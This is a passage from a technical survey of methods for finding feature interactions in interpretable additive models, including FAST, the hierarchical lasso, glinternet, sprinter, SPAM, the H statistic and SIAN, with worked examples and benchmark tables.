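FAST does not remove main effects from the quadrants, because the first stage is supposed to have already captured everything single features can explain. If that stage stops too early, the main effects it missed raise the scores of pairs. Suppose there are 400 cases, and the residuals still average +0.2 in the half with high x₁ and −0.2 in the other half. Every pair that contains x₁ then scores at least 400 × 0.04 = 16, whether or not x₁ interacts with anything.

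A naive program would go through the whole dataset again for each combination of cuts. FAST goes through it once per pair. It sorts each feature into b intervals, which produces a grid of b × b cells, and records the sum of the residuals and the number of cases in each cell. It then builds a lookup table of running totals, in which the entry for row p and column q covers all cells up to that row and that column:

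$$a[p][q] = a[p-1][q] + \text{(sum of the cells in row } p \text{ up to column } q)$$

Each entry is the total for one quadrant of the corresponding cut. FAST also keeps cumulative histograms, running totals for each feature alone. Subtracting the known quadrant from these totals gives the other three, so scoring a cut takes a small, fixed number of operations regardless of the dataset's size.

The number of operations per pair is proportional to N + b², where N is the number of cases and b is the number of intervals. The naive program would take about N × b². With 10,000 cases and 256 intervals, the faster method takes roughly 75,000 operations per pair instead of 650 million.

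The four quadrants serve only to rank the pairs. The analyst takes the top K, with K set by the available computing power, and fits a full surface for each to the residuals. Lou and colleagues build these surfaces from small pieces with three cuts each, one on the first feature and then one on the second feature on each side of that cut. They do not use ordinary regression trees, which choose their first cut by how much that cut alone reduces the error. Once the main effects are in place, no single cut helps, so a tree would choose its first cut practically at random.

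### An exclusive-or pattern

In an exclusive-or pattern, the outcome depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. Suppose the main-effects stage leaves residuals for 400 cases, 100 in each quadrant of x₁ and x₂. Each residual is +1 if the features are both low or both high, and −1 otherwise.

| x₁ | x₂ | Cases | Sum of residuals | Part of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 100 | +100 | 100 |
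| low | high | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| high | low | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| high | high | 100 | +100 | 100 |

The squared residuals and the score both total 400, so the four means explain the residuals completely. If the residuals varied around +1 and −1 instead of equalling them, the score would still be 400, and only the variation within the quadrants would remain unexplained.

The lookup table gives a residual sum of +100 for the low-low quadrant. The residuals of all cases with low x₁ sum to zero, so the low-high quadrant must be −100. The residuals of all cases with low x₂ also sum to zero, so the high-low quadrant is −100. Since the overall total is zero, the high-high quadrant is +100.

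A method that examined x₁ alone would get an average residual of zero on both sides of the cut, and likewise for x₂. In MARS, no first hinge in either feature would reduce the squared error. A product term would capture only part of the pattern. If both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the pattern changes at zero, the score for x₁x₂ is about 225 out of 400, because the product is close to zero near the axes, where the residuals are still +1 or −1.

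The score depends a good deal on where the cuts fall. If FAST could cut x₁ only at its lower quartile, while still cutting x₂ in the middle, the score would drop to 133. FAST therefore tries every combination of cuts. An earlier method, GUIDE, always cuts at the medians and counts only how many residuals in each quadrant are positive or negative. Lou and colleagues consider GUIDE less sensitive than FAST, though perhaps more robust to outliers.

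### Tests on known functions

In 2013, Lou and colleagues tested FAST on a formula with ten features, in which 11 of the 45 pairs interact. With 10,000 cases, FAST ranked ten of those 11 pairs at the top but placed the last one, x₈ with x₁₀, below a pair that doesn't interact. The interaction between x₈ and x₁₀ is weak, and earlier researchers who used the same formula with 5,000 cases had not counted any pair containing x₈ as interacting.

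Two slower methods ranked all 11 true pairs first. One fits a model with every pair and tests the significance of each. The other, Grove, trains a separate model for each pair, prevents it from representing that pair's interaction, and measures how much accuracy drops. Grove took almost a week. FAST took about ten seconds, nearly all of it spent fitting the main effects, and ranked the pairs in less than a second. Missing one weak pair seems acceptable given how much faster FAST is.

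The next test used randomly generated functions and measured average precision, which is 1 if every true pair ranks above every false one. With 10 features, 25 randomly drawn terms and a million cases, FAST ranked the pairs perfectly in most trials. With 100 features and 1,000 random terms, it needed about a million cases or more for an average precision above 0.7. It did poorly with fewer cases than the 4,950 possible pairs.

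The second result is discouraging because few datasets with 100 features have a million rows. But the test functions had unusually many interactions. They were generated so that roughly a quarter of all pairs truly interact, and each of the 1,000 terms accounts for only a small part of the outcome. A dataset with a few strong interactions should need far fewer rows, though this test does not measure how many.

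The number of intervals had a milder effect. Eight per feature worked best, and precision fell slightly with more or fewer. With too few intervals, FAST cannot place its cuts well, and with too many, it has more chances to find a high score in noise. All of these tests used independently generated features. Correlated features can push false pairs up the ranking, as they can for any method that scores pairs in isolation.

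### What accuracy can prove about a selection

On the letter-recognition task, adding pairs halved the error rate to 8.62%, compared with 6.16% for random forests. This result is not evidence for FAST, because the dataset's 16 features form only 120 pairs and Lou and colleagues included all of them.

Lou and colleagues needed FAST to select pairs in only five of their ten real datasets, and in those five they gave the model FAST's top 1,000 pairs. For comparison, they also tried 1,000 random pairs, and pairs made from the features with the strongest main effects. The table shows root mean squared errors for Pole and MSLR10k and percentage errors for the other datasets.

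| Dataset | Possible pairs | Share covered by 1,000 | No pairs | Random pairs | Pairs of strong features | FAST pairs | Random forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 1,128 | 89% | 21.62 | 11.37 | 10.81 | 10.59 | 11.38 |
| Spambase | 1,596 | 63% | 5.09 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.78 | 4.76 |
| Physics | 3,003 | 33% | 28.83 | 28.82 | 28.76 | 28.20 | 28.48 |
| MSLR10k | 9,180 | 11% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
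| Gisette | 12.5 million | 0.008% | 3.95 | 3.53 | 3.08 | 2.91 | 3.25 |

The results on Pole show that pairs are valuable in that dataset, but they are very weak evidence of how well FAST picks them. Random pairs cut the error from 21.62 to 11.37, which is 93% of the improvement that FAST achieved. They did so well because FAST and the random selection each took 1,000 of only 1,128 possible pairs. Any particular pair had an 89% chance of being in the random set, and the two sets must share at least 872 pairs.

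Physics is a much better test. A random third of the pairs barely changed the error, while the pairs from FAST brought it below that of random forests. This improvement is small in absolute terms, but it is two to four times the standard deviations that Lou and colleagues report for these models. On Spambase, the differences are smaller than the standard deviations, so they could easily be due to chance.

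The random pairs on Gisette made up less than a ten-thousandth of all pairs, yet they gave 40% of the improvement that FAST did. Chance may again explain this, because the standard deviations are as large as 0.65. The random pairs may also have helped without capturing any interactions. A pair surface can correct a main effect that the first stage fitted badly, and if many features carry similar information, one pair can stand in for another.

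The pairs in the column for strong features were chosen without any interaction score, yet on Gisette they achieved 84% of the improvement from FAST. Knowing which features matter may be enough to get most of that improvement, at least when the model has room for 1,000 pairs.

A gain in accuracy therefore shows that a set of pairs contains something useful, but not that every pair in the set interacts or that the pairs outside it don't. To test the selection itself, an analyst should compare a small selected set with random sets of the same size. Ten random pairs would cover less than 1% of the possible pairs in Pole, so if they did nearly as well as the ten best from FAST, the ranking would be of little use.

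### How InterpretML runs the search

InterpretML still follows the same sequence of steps as the 2013 method. By default, it uses three times as many pairs as features for classification and five times as many for regression, according to InterpretML's *Hyperparameters*.

InterpretML also provides the ranking as a separate function, *measure_interactions*. It takes the features, the outcome and, optionally, an existing model whose predictions serve as the starting point. It evaluates every pair unless the user gives it a list, and returns the pairs in order, each with its strength.

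Without a starting model, the function has no fitted main effects to subtract, and a pair could score well only because one of its features has a strong effect alone. The worked example in the documentation therefore fits a model with main effects only, passes it to the function and takes the top ten of the 91 pairs in the Adult census data. A model with these pairs predicted the test data almost exactly as well as one with the pairs the software picks automatically. The example then passes the model with the ten pairs back to the function to rank all 364 possible triples.

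An analyst can use the same option to approximate the ideal algorithm that Lou and colleagues found too slow, by passing the refitted model back to the function after adding each pair. This is now quite practical on a moderately sized dataset, and it shows whether the second-ranked pair still scores well once the first is in the model.

The function allows up to 32 intervals per feature by default, whereas Lou and colleagues used 8 in their 2013 experiments on real data. This raises the number of cut combinations per pair from 49 to 961, so cuts can follow a pattern more closely, but noise also has more chances to produce a high score. The function requires at least two cases on each side of a split, which is a weak safeguard against this.

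InterpretML (2024) also changed the score to use hessians, which measure how sharply the loss curves at the current prediction. Such a score usually replaces the number of cases, n_q, in the four-quadrant formula with the sum of the hessians. The two versions are equivalent for squared error. For a yes-or-no outcome, the hessian of a case with predicted probability p is p(1 − p), so a case at 50% counts about 25 times as much in the denominator as one at 1%. Different versions of the software can therefore rank candidates differently on the same data.

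An old EBM's version also matters because releases before December 2019 had a major bug in part of the pair selection, so the model's pairs may not be the ones that FAST should have chosen. InterpretML (2019) fixed the bug that month and urged everyone who used interactions to upgrade immediately.

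## Choosing terms together in one regression

Greedy selection adds interactions one at a time and never removes one. A joint regression fits the coefficients of all the candidates at once, with a penalty that makes many of the coefficients exactly zero. The model keeps the terms with nonzero coefficients. Because the coefficients are fitted together, a term stays in the model only if it explains something that the other terms do not.

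### The lasso over main effects and products

The lasso is a linear regression that charges for the size of each coefficient. If the candidates are all the features and all their pairwise products, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \Big(y_i - b - \sum_j w_j x_{ij} - \sum_{j<k} c_{jk}\, x_{ij} x_{ik}\Big)^2 + \lambda \Big(\sum_j |w_j| + \sum_{j<k} |c_{jk}|\Big)$$

Here i indexes the cases, w_j is the coefficient of feature j, and c_jk is the coefficient of the product of features j and k. A higher λ leaves fewer terms in the model, and analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation. Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani (2012), in *A lasso for hierarchical interactions*, call this version the all-pairs lasso. They standardise the features before multiplying them and then centre the products.

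Suppose a candidate term has values z, scaled so that z·z = 1, and the other terms leave a residual r. Ordinary least squares would give the candidate the coefficient z·r. The lasso moves this coefficient towards zero by λ, or sets it to zero if its absolute value is at most λ.

A joint fit can therefore drop a redundant pair. Suppose the outcome is exactly z₁, and another product, z₂, has a correlation of 0.8 with z₁. Scored separately, z₁ explains all of the variance and z₂ explains 64%, so a ranking computed once would put both near the top. With λ = 0.3, the lasso gives z₁ a coefficient of 0.7, which leaves a residual of 0.3z₁. The covariance of z₂ with that residual is 0.24, which is less than λ, so z₂ gets a coefficient of zero. The same happens for any λ below 1, because the covariance is then 0.8λ.

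In the example, the penalty also shrinks the lasso's estimate to 0.7, although the true coefficient is 1. If two candidates are almost identical, the lasso tends to keep only one, and noise partly determines which.

*Reluctant Interaction Modeling* (Yu, Bien and Tibshirani, 2019) points out another weakness of the all-pairs lasso. It penalizes main effects and products at the same rate, although products are harder to interpret and far more numerous. With 100 features, there are 100 main effects and 4,950 products, and the lasso can select a product that happens to correlate strongly with a main effect instead of the main effect itself. The method also requires a lot of computation. With 2,000 features and 1,000 cases, the products alone fill a table of two billion numbers, and the usual algorithms go through it many times.

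### The hierarchy rule

Statisticians often use the hierarchy rule to protect main effects. The strong form of the rule allows an interaction only if both of its features have main effects in the model. The weak form requires a main effect for at least one of them.

Besides the argument from arbitrary zero points, Bien and colleagues give two reasons for the rule. The first comes from the statistician David Cox, who argued in 1984 that large main effects are more likely than small ones to lead to appreciable interactions. A search that focuses on features with large main effects should therefore find more true interactions from the same amount of data.

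The other reason is to limit how many features someone has to measure to make a prediction. Bien and colleagues distinguish this number from the number of nonzero coefficients. A model with 15 coefficients could consist of five main effects and all ten pairwise products of those features, or of 15 products that share no features, which would require measuring 30. In a test that used fatty acids to identify olive oils from one Italian region, models with five coefficients needed four measurements on average under the strong rule and six without it.

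Yu and colleagues find the arguments for the rule most convincing for continuous features and harder to defend for categorical ones, whose zero is often meaningful. *Reluctant Interaction Modeling in Generalized Linear Models* (Lu and Yu, 2024) cites genetic studies in which variants influence a trait jointly rather than individually. In such cases, the rule can exclude a pure interaction.

Whether a model obeys the rule can also depend on whether it is written in terms of centred features or the original units. A model that contains only a product of centred features breaks the rule, but converting it back to the original units adds main effects for both features. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani (2025), in *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling*, note that this happens automatically whenever software standardises the features and then converts the coefficients back, unless the features already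 had means of zero.

An analyst can impose the rule on the selected model without believing that it holds in reality. *Aggregated Sure Independence Screening for Variable Selection with Interaction Structures* (2024) recommends the strong form during screening even when the true model has interactions without main effects. This works only if the procedure can add a weak main effect in order to include a strong interaction, and procedures differ greatly in their ability to do so.

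### Giving each feature a budget

The hierarchical lasso of Bien and colleagues starts from the all-pairs lasso and gives each feature a budget for its interactions:

$$\sum_{k \neq j} |c_{jk}| \le |w_j|$$

The coefficients of all products that contain feature j cannot add up to more than the size of j's main effect. This limit applies to both features in a product, so the product can enter the model only if both have main effects.

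This constraint makes the problem hard to solve. A main effect of 1 or −1 allows interactions with a total size of 1, but a main effect of 0 allows none, so an algorithm that improves the fit in small steps can get stuck at a main effect with the wrong sign. Bien and colleagues avoid this by splitting each main effect into two nonnegative parts. The difference between the parts is the main effect, and their sum limits the total size of the feature's interactions. With parts of 3 and 2, the main effect is only 1, but the interactions can total 5. The penalty applies to both parts, so a higher limit still means a larger penalty. Two nonzero parts would give a main effect of exactly zero only if they were equal, which has probability zero with continuous outcomes.

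Where a feature has not used up its budget, the method behaves like the all-pairs lasso. Where feature j has used up its budget, the threshold for its main effect falls from λ to λ − α_j, and the threshold for its product with feature k rises to λ + α_j + α_k. The fit determines the values of α_j and α_k. For example, if λ is 10, α_j is 4 and α_k is 1, the thresholds are 6 and 9 for the two main effects and 15 for their product.

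Bien and colleagues tested the hierarchical lasso on simulated data with 100 cases, 30 features and 435 possible pairs. When the true model obeyed the strong rule, the methods that imposed the rule predicted best. When the true interactions involved only features without main effects, the hierarchical lasso still predicted better than the all-pairs lasso, although it found fewer of the true pairs. With 435 products to choose from, the all-pairs lasso missed many of the main effects, which carried most of the signal. It did better than the hierarchical lasso only when the true model had no main effects.

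### Forward selection and screening under the rule

The same simulations included greedy forward selection. Bien and colleagues imposed the strong rule by letting it add a product only when both of the product's features were already in the model. They suspect that statisticians use this version of the rule most.

The procedure considers a product of two features only after both have entered the model for their own main effects. This rule makes it fast, because a model with ten main effects leaves only 45 possible products, however many features the dataset has. But when the true interactions violated the rule, the procedure predicted about as well as a model with main effects only. The hierarchical lasso determines all the coefficients together, so a strong interaction can pull its main effects into the model.

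Hao and Zhang developed a staged method of this kind in 2014 for data with very many features. Yu and colleagues object that such methods often work only if an early stage detects every true main effect, which requires strong assumptions about the features and the sizes of the effects.

One alternative is to screen for features that take part in interactions, whether or not they have main effects. Fan, Kong and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Pursuit with Feature Screening and Selection*, screen for these features separately from main effects, then run a penalised regression on the reduced set. According to Yu and colleagues, this works best when the true interactions share a few features. For example, twenty interactions among seven features are easier to find this way than twenty interactions among forty features.

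### Groups that contain their own main effects

Glinternet, which Lim and Hastie (2013) introduced in *Learning interactions through hierarchical group-lasso regularization*, enforces the strong rule by how it groups coefficients. It uses the group lasso, which penalizes the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients in each group. This penalty usually sets either all the coefficients in a group to zero or none of them.

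Each feature has its own group, and so does each pair. A pair's group contains the interaction and another copy of both main effects, so if the group enters the model, both main effects do too. A feature's final main effect is the sum of all its copies.

Lim and Hastie prove that, for categorical features, this is equivalent to making the pair's group a plain table with one coefficient for each combination of categories. In the house-price example, a table with 100,000 for big houses in good locations and zero in the other three cells averages 25,000. The remaining variation splits into a location effect, a size effect and an interaction, each ±25,000. The table therefore already contains the main effects, and the software doesn't need a separate constraint to add them.

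Glinternet starts with a penalty so high that the model is empty, then lowers it step by step. The user can stop once the model has a set number of interactions, or choose the penalty by cross-validation. For large problems, an optional first stage reduces the candidate set. One version of that stage uses boosted trees with two levels of splits, which choose an interaction only after splitting on one of its features.

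### Preferring main effects without requiring them

Yu and colleagues replace the hierarchy rule with a weaker principle, which they call reluctance: "One should prefer main effects over interactions if all else is equal." An interaction has to explain something that no combination of main effects in the model can, but its own features don't need main effects.

Suppose almost every house with a pool also has a garden. If pool and garden are yes-or-no features, their product is then nearly the same as pool alone. If the price depends on pool + garden + pool × garden, then 2 × pool + garden predicts it almost as well, and a reluctant method chooses this simpler formula. Similarly, if two continuous features are almost equal, their product is almost the square of either one, so a curved main effect can replace the product.

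The procedure, sprinter, has three steps:

1. Fit a lasso with main effects only, including squared features if desired, and compute the residual.
2. Correlate every product with the residual and keep the m products with the strongest correlations.
3. Fit another lasso to the residual, using all the main effects and the products from step 2, and add the result to the model from step 1.

Yu and colleagues recommend setting m to the number of cases divided by its natural logarithm, which gives 145 products for 1,000 cases. Only step 2 examines every pair, once, without storing the products. With 2,000 features, sprinter is about 100 times faster than the all-pairs lasso.

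Step 2 still scores products one at a time, so sprinter is only partly a joint method. The lasso in step 3 can remove redundant products from the shortlist, but if near-copies of one strong product fill all 145 places, the lasso cannot recover the pairs they displaced.

Steps 1 and 2 rely on residuals and correlations, which have no single natural counterpart for outcomes such as yes-or-no answers or counts. For these outcomes, Lu and Yu use the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed outcomes. They fit the main effects and hold that fit fixed. They then add each product to the model separately and find the coefficient that maximizes the likelihood. They keep the products with the largest coefficients and can then refit all the terms together.

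Holding the main effects fixed saves a lot of computation, because each candidate requires a search over one number instead of the coefficients of every feature. Lu and Yu prove that, with unlimited data, the shortcut gives a product a coefficient of zero exactly when a full refit would. Their program fitted a model with about two million candidate interactions in under 30 seconds, including cross-validation.

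### How many of the selected pairs are true

Echarghaoui and Tibshirani compared glinternet and sprinter with their own method, uniPairs, which scores each product in a small regression containing only that product and its two features, then passes the best products to a penalised regression. The simulated true models had either six interactions or none. The datasets had 80 to 400 features and 100 to 1,000 cases, and varied in noise and correlation. The table shows averages over all runs, and its uniPairs results are for the two-stage version with the stricter cutoff.

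| | glinternet | sprinter | uniPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained in new data | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Share of true pairs found | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Share of selected pairs that are false | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Number of selected pairs | 6,158 | 20 | 4 |

Glinternet and sprinter predicted almost equally well, but one selected about 300 times as many pairs as the other. Most of the selected pairs were false in both models, so reading either model as a list of real interactions would be badly misleading.

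The averages in the second row apparently count runs without true interactions as zero, which makes every method look worse there. The false share for uniPairs is low partly because it selected no pairs in some runs, and therefore no false ones. Echarghaoui and Tibshirani also used a faster variant of sprinter that fixes the penalty for the main effects before the search for products begins. Yu and colleagues had warned that this variant can do much worse when there are no main effects, and one of the five kinds of true model had none. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that a joint fit chosen for prediction can contain a great many unnecessary terms.

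### Charging for the number of terms

The lasso charges as much for one coefficient of 10 as for ten coefficients of 1. For a reader, ten terms are much more work than one. Ibrahim, Mazumder and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Census Survey Response Rates with Parsimonious Additive Models and Structured Interactions*, charge for the number of terms directly. Their model uses smooth curves and pair surfaces, and minimises

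$$\text{mean squared error} + \lambda_1 \times \text{roughness} + \lambda_2\,(M + \alpha P)$$

where M is the number of main effects, P is the number of pairs, and α, which is at least 1, makes a pair as expensive as a main effect or more so. Once a term is in the model, making it larger costs nothing extra apart from any added roughness, so this penalty shrinks strong effects less than the lasso does.

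Finding the exact optimum requires comparing combinations of terms, which is feasible only for small and moderate problems. For larger ones, the algorithm cycles through the terms, fitting each curve or surface to what the others leave unexplained and keeping it only if the improvement exceeds the penalty for including it. Unlike greedy selection, the algorithm can remove a term in a later cycle.

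The purpose of the study was to predict which US neighbourhoods would respond poorly to surveys. The Census Bureau had estimated that one additional percentage point of self-response saves about $85 million in follow-up visits. It had also run a public competition for predictive models, but the best entry used nearly 340 features in a form the bureau could not interpret. The bureau adopted a linear model with 25 features instead.

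Ibrahim and colleagues trained their model on 74,000 neighbourhoods with 40 features, which form 780 possible pairs.

| Model | Main effects | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso with products | 37 | 555 | Baseline |
| Smooth terms, most accurate version | 8 | 92 | Better than the lasso |
| Smooth terms, smaller version | 3 | 33 | Similar to the lasso |

They report that their approach predicts at least as well as boosted trees and neural networks. The data also contain interactions that make practical sense. For example, each additional percentage point of renters goes with a 0.33-point drop in the response rate where many residents speak little English, but only a 0.21-point drop where few do.

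The reduction from 592 terms to 36 can't be credited to counting terms alone, because the two models also use different kinds of terms. The lasso may need several products to approximate one curved surface. The 36 smooth terms would also have about 900 coefficients, more than the lasso's 592, if each has about 25, the figure Ibrahim and colleagues give for a larger version of the data. But a person can read 36 graphs much more easily than 592 coefficients, and 92 pairs is still a long list.

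### Selecting terms while a network trains

Neural networks learn by small adjustments, but the number of terms in a model can only change in whole steps. *GRAND-SLAMIN' Interpretable Additive Modeling with Structural Constraints*, by Ibrahim, Afriat and colleagues, therefore multiplies each term by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that training adjusts along with the term. A penalty on open gates favours models with fewer terms, and a second penalty pushes each gate towards exactly 0 or 1.

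The gates can also enforce the hierarchy rule. Let a_j and a_k be the gates of two main effects and a_jk a gate for their pair. The model multiplies the pair surface by one of these expressions:

| Rule | Multiplier for the pair surface |
|---|---|
| None | a_jk |
| Weak hierarchy | (a_j + a_k − a_j a_k) a_jk |
| Strong hierarchy | a_j a_k a_jk |

Under the strong rule, the pair disappears if either main effect does. Under the weak rule, it disappears only if both main effects do or its own gate is closed. Training adjusts all the gates together, so a useful pair can keep a small main effect's gate open, much as in the hierarchical lasso.

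When a gate reaches zero, the program stops computing that term, which can make training up to ten times faster. But a term cannot return once its gate has closed, so a pair that becomes useful late in training may already be gone. When there are around 100,000 possible pairs, GRAND-SLAMIN first screens them with small decision trees and keeps perhaps 10,000. It reports no loss of accuracy from this screening, but a pair that fails it never gets a gate.

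In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026) let the user set the number of terms before training. Training then chooses the features for each term by adjusting selection weights, as in Koike's BAM. With 50,000 features and 50 pair terms, the method needs five million of these weights. Training a separate network for each of the 1.25 billion possible pairs would be infeasible. In their tests, the ordinary versions with all pairs could not run on more than 100 features.

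The user therefore knows before training how many graphs there will be. There may be fewer different interactions than graphs, because the model's formula allows two terms to use the same pair of features. The method outperformed networks given features chosen beforehand with a separate score, which supports selecting features during training, at least for accuracy.

### Keeping every product

SPAM, which Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022) present in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, avoids selection altogether. In its simplest form with pairs, the model is

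$$b + \sum_j w_j x_j + \sum_{i=1}^{r} d_i\,(u_{i1}x_1 + u_{i2}x_2 + \dots + u_{ip}x_p)^2$$

Each squared sum contains every product at once. For example, (x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃)² expands to three squares plus 4x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₃ − 4x₂x₃, so three weights determine all three pair coefficients. In general, the coefficient of x_jx_k is

$$2\sum_{i=1}^{r} d_i\, u_{ij}\, u_{ik}$$

The number of squared sums, r, is the rank. With 100,000 features there are five billion pairs, but a model of rank 100 needs only about ten million weights for them. Dubey and colleagues trained models on datasets with this many features, and found that pairs were enough to match deep neural networks on most of their tabular datasets.

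A low-rank model saves weights by tying the pair coefficients together. A single product such as x₁x₂ needs two squared sums, because it equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². Ten products that share no features need a rank of 20. With a lower rank, the model can only approximate them and will usually also give nonzero coefficients to other pairs. Low rank therefore works better when many features interact in a common pattern than when there are a few isolated interactions.

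It also makes the model harder to read. Anyone can look up the exact coefficient of a given pair, but almost none of the coefficients will be zero, and the 40 census features have 780 of them. Dubey and colleagues tested their explanations on people and report that these were more faithful than explanations added to a black-box model afterwards. An additive model should easily do better on faithfulness, because its explanation consists of the terms it uses to predict. The comparison doesn't show whether readers would do better with a short list of selected pairs.

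### Matching the method to the data

With up to a few hundred features, the hierarchical lasso is a good choice if measurements are expensive or there is reason to expect main effects. Lim and Hastie put its practical limit at about 1,000 features, and Echarghaoui and Tibshirani found it too slow to include in their simulations. If the features are categorical and interactions may occur without main effects, the all-pairs lasso is safer, as long as there are enough cases to detect the main effects among the many product terms.

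Glinternet can handle larger problems, including a genetic dataset with 26,801 variables and 3,500 cases. It suits exploratory work in which missing a true pair is worse than checking many false ones. For still larger problems, reluctant modelling may be the only practical option among these regressions. Yu and colleagues ran sprinter on ten billion candidates (about 140,000 features) in under seven hours on a single processor. Sprinter's low share of true pairs in the later simulations is a reason to treat its result mainly as a predictive model and only secondarily as a list of interactions.

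All of these methods use products, so they can miss interactions of other shapes. The smooth terms of the census study or the gated terms of GRAND-SLAMIN are better suited to data with tens of thousands of cases and strongly curved effects. A preset number of terms makes sense when the reader's time is the main constraint. SPAM is suitable when prediction matters most and users only need to look up particular pairs.

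Whatever the method, the analyst should also fit a model with the main effects alone. When Bien and colleagues predicted how HIV mutations affect resistance to six drugs, the model without interactions appeared to be the best for several of the drugs.

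## Taking candidates from a more flexible model

FAST scores each pair of features in isolation, and most of the joint regressions test only products of features. A boosted-tree model or a neural network, however, can learn combinations of several features in almost any form. An analyst can train such a model first, measure which features it combines, and add those combinations to the additive model as terms. Researchers often call the flexible model the teacher and the additive model the student.

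The student usually takes only the feature names from its teacher. It learns the shape of each term from the original data, so it does not have to copy the teacher's predictions.

The teacher is useful because the analyst can query it. The data contain one price for each house, but a trained model can also predict what that house would cost if it were bigger or in a different place. Most ways of measuring a teacher's interactions rely on comparing such predictions.

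### Partial dependence and the H statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, measure interactions through partial dependence. This is the teacher's average prediction when the analyst fixes some features and leaves the others as they are in the data. For a big house in a good location, the analyst changes every house in the dataset to big and well located, keeps its other features, and averages the predictions:

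$$\hat F_{jk}(x_j, x_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_j,\, x_k,\, \text{other features of case } i)$$

Here F is the teacher and N is the number of cases. The partial dependence on a single feature, F̂_j, works the same way with only that feature fixed. Friedman and Popescu centre all these functions to average zero. If features j and k do not interact in the teacher, F̂_jk equals F̂_j + F̂_k. The H statistic measures how far this fails. At the feature values of case i, write J_i for the partial dependence on both features together, and A_i and B_i for the partial dependence on feature j alone and on feature k alone. Then

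$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i (J_i - A_i - B_i)^2}{\sum_i J_i^2}$$

Suppose a teacher has learned the house prices with the interaction exactly, and there are equally many houses of each kind. In thousands, the centred values are:

| House | Joint | Location alone | Size alone | Joint minus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, big | +150 | +50 | +75 | +25 |
| good, small | −50 | +50 | −75 | −25 |
| bad, big | 0 | −50 | +75 | −25 |
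| bad, small | −100 | −50 | −75 | +25 |

The squares in the last column add up to 2,500 and those in the "Joint" column to 35,000, so H² is 0.07. The interaction accounts for 7% of the variation in the pair's joint effect. The denominator contains only that joint effect, so a pair that hardly influences the predictions can still have a high H.

Each value of F̂_jk takes N predictions and the formula needs N values, so a single pair takes a million predictions with 1,000 cases. Friedman and Popescu reduce the work by first testing whether a feature interacts with any other, then looking for partners only for the features that do. A further version of the statistic tests triples.

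Noise in the training data usually makes H larger than zero even when no features interact. To measure this effect, Friedman and Popescu fit a model with main effects only, shuffle its residuals among the cases and add them back to its predictions. This produces an outcome with no interactions. They train a new teacher on it and compute H again, repeating the process ten times to get a baseline for each statistic.

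They tried this on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 features, of which 92 had no effect. The outcome contained one three-way interaction and one pair. Compared with the baseline, the statistics indicated both interactions and no others. However, the features were independent, which makes the task easier. With correlated features, partial dependence can require predictions for combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a one-room house with a huge living area. Friedman notes that this matters only when the fixed features both correlate and interact with the features being averaged over.

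### Rules taken from trees

A path from the top of a decision tree to any lower node defines a rule, such as "big and in a good location". RuleFit, Friedman and Popescu's own method, grows several hundred small trees and treats each rule as a yes-or-no feature. It then fits a lasso to the rules and the original features. In the simulation, 333 trees produced about 2,000 rules, and the final model had 351 terms. The second most important term was "x₁ ≥ 0.35 and x₂ ≥ 0.45 and x₃ ≥ 0.45", which combines the three features in the three-way interaction.

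An analyst can use the features named in the important rules as candidates for an additive model. Tree size limits these candidates, because a tree with L end points can produce rules with at most L − 1 features. Friedman and Popescu vary tree size at random around an average of four end points.

Two features can appear in the same rule without interacting in the full model. Suppose one rule adds 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both high, and another subtracts 1 when both are low. Each rule alone is an interaction, but if we code high as 1 and low as 0, they sum to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which has no interaction. Friedman and Popescu therefore compute H on the complete model instead of relying on individual rules.

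### Weights and differences in a neural network

In a standard neural network, two features can interact only if both feed into the same hidden unit, directly or through earlier layers. Neural interaction detection, which Tsang, Cheng and Liu introduced in 2017, looks for such features using the network's weights. Large weights into a shared unit are weaker evidence of an interaction than a change in the predictions, because the contributions of different units can cancel out, as those of rules can.

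Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, measure changes in the predictions instead. For each case and pair of features, they compare four predictions:

$$D = f(a_j, a_k) - f(b_j, a_k) - f(a_j, b_k) + f(b_j, b_k)$$

Here a_j and a_k are the case's own values, b_j and b_k are reference values, and the other features stay fixed. For a big house in a good location, with a small house in a bad location as the reference, D is 400 − 250 − 200 + 150 = 100 thousand, the extra value of having both. The score divides D by the sizes of the two changes, squares the result and averages it over cases. This approximates the average squared second derivative. The exact second derivative would be useless because these networks are made up of flat pieces, on which it is zero.

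Squaring before averaging lets the score detect patterns that pair surfaces miss, such as x₁x₂x₃ with features spread evenly around zero. In this example, the joint effect of x₁ and x₂ averages to zero, but its square does not. For independent two-valued features, Enouen and Liu prove that a set's score is the sum of the squared strengths of all interactions that contain it. A three-way interaction therefore raises the scores of its pairs and single features.

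SIAN uses this to search for higher-order interactions step by step. It scores single features and keeps those above a threshold. It then considers a pair only if enough of the pair's subsets have passed, and does the same for triples and larger sets. MARS also builds on smaller terms and can miss pure interactions, but SIAN can find them because a feature whose effect averages zero still has a large squared effect. The drawback is that SIAN can also select terms the additive model doesn't need. For x₁x₂x₃, it would select all three main effects and all three pairs as well as the triple, although the triple alone is enough.

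The table shows mean squared errors on test data for the teacher and for SIAN models with different limits on the number of features per term.

| Dataset | Teacher | One feature | Up to two | Up to three | Up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance energy | 0.945 | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.374 | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 |
| California house prices | 0.283 | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 |
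| Song release year | 0.791 | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 |

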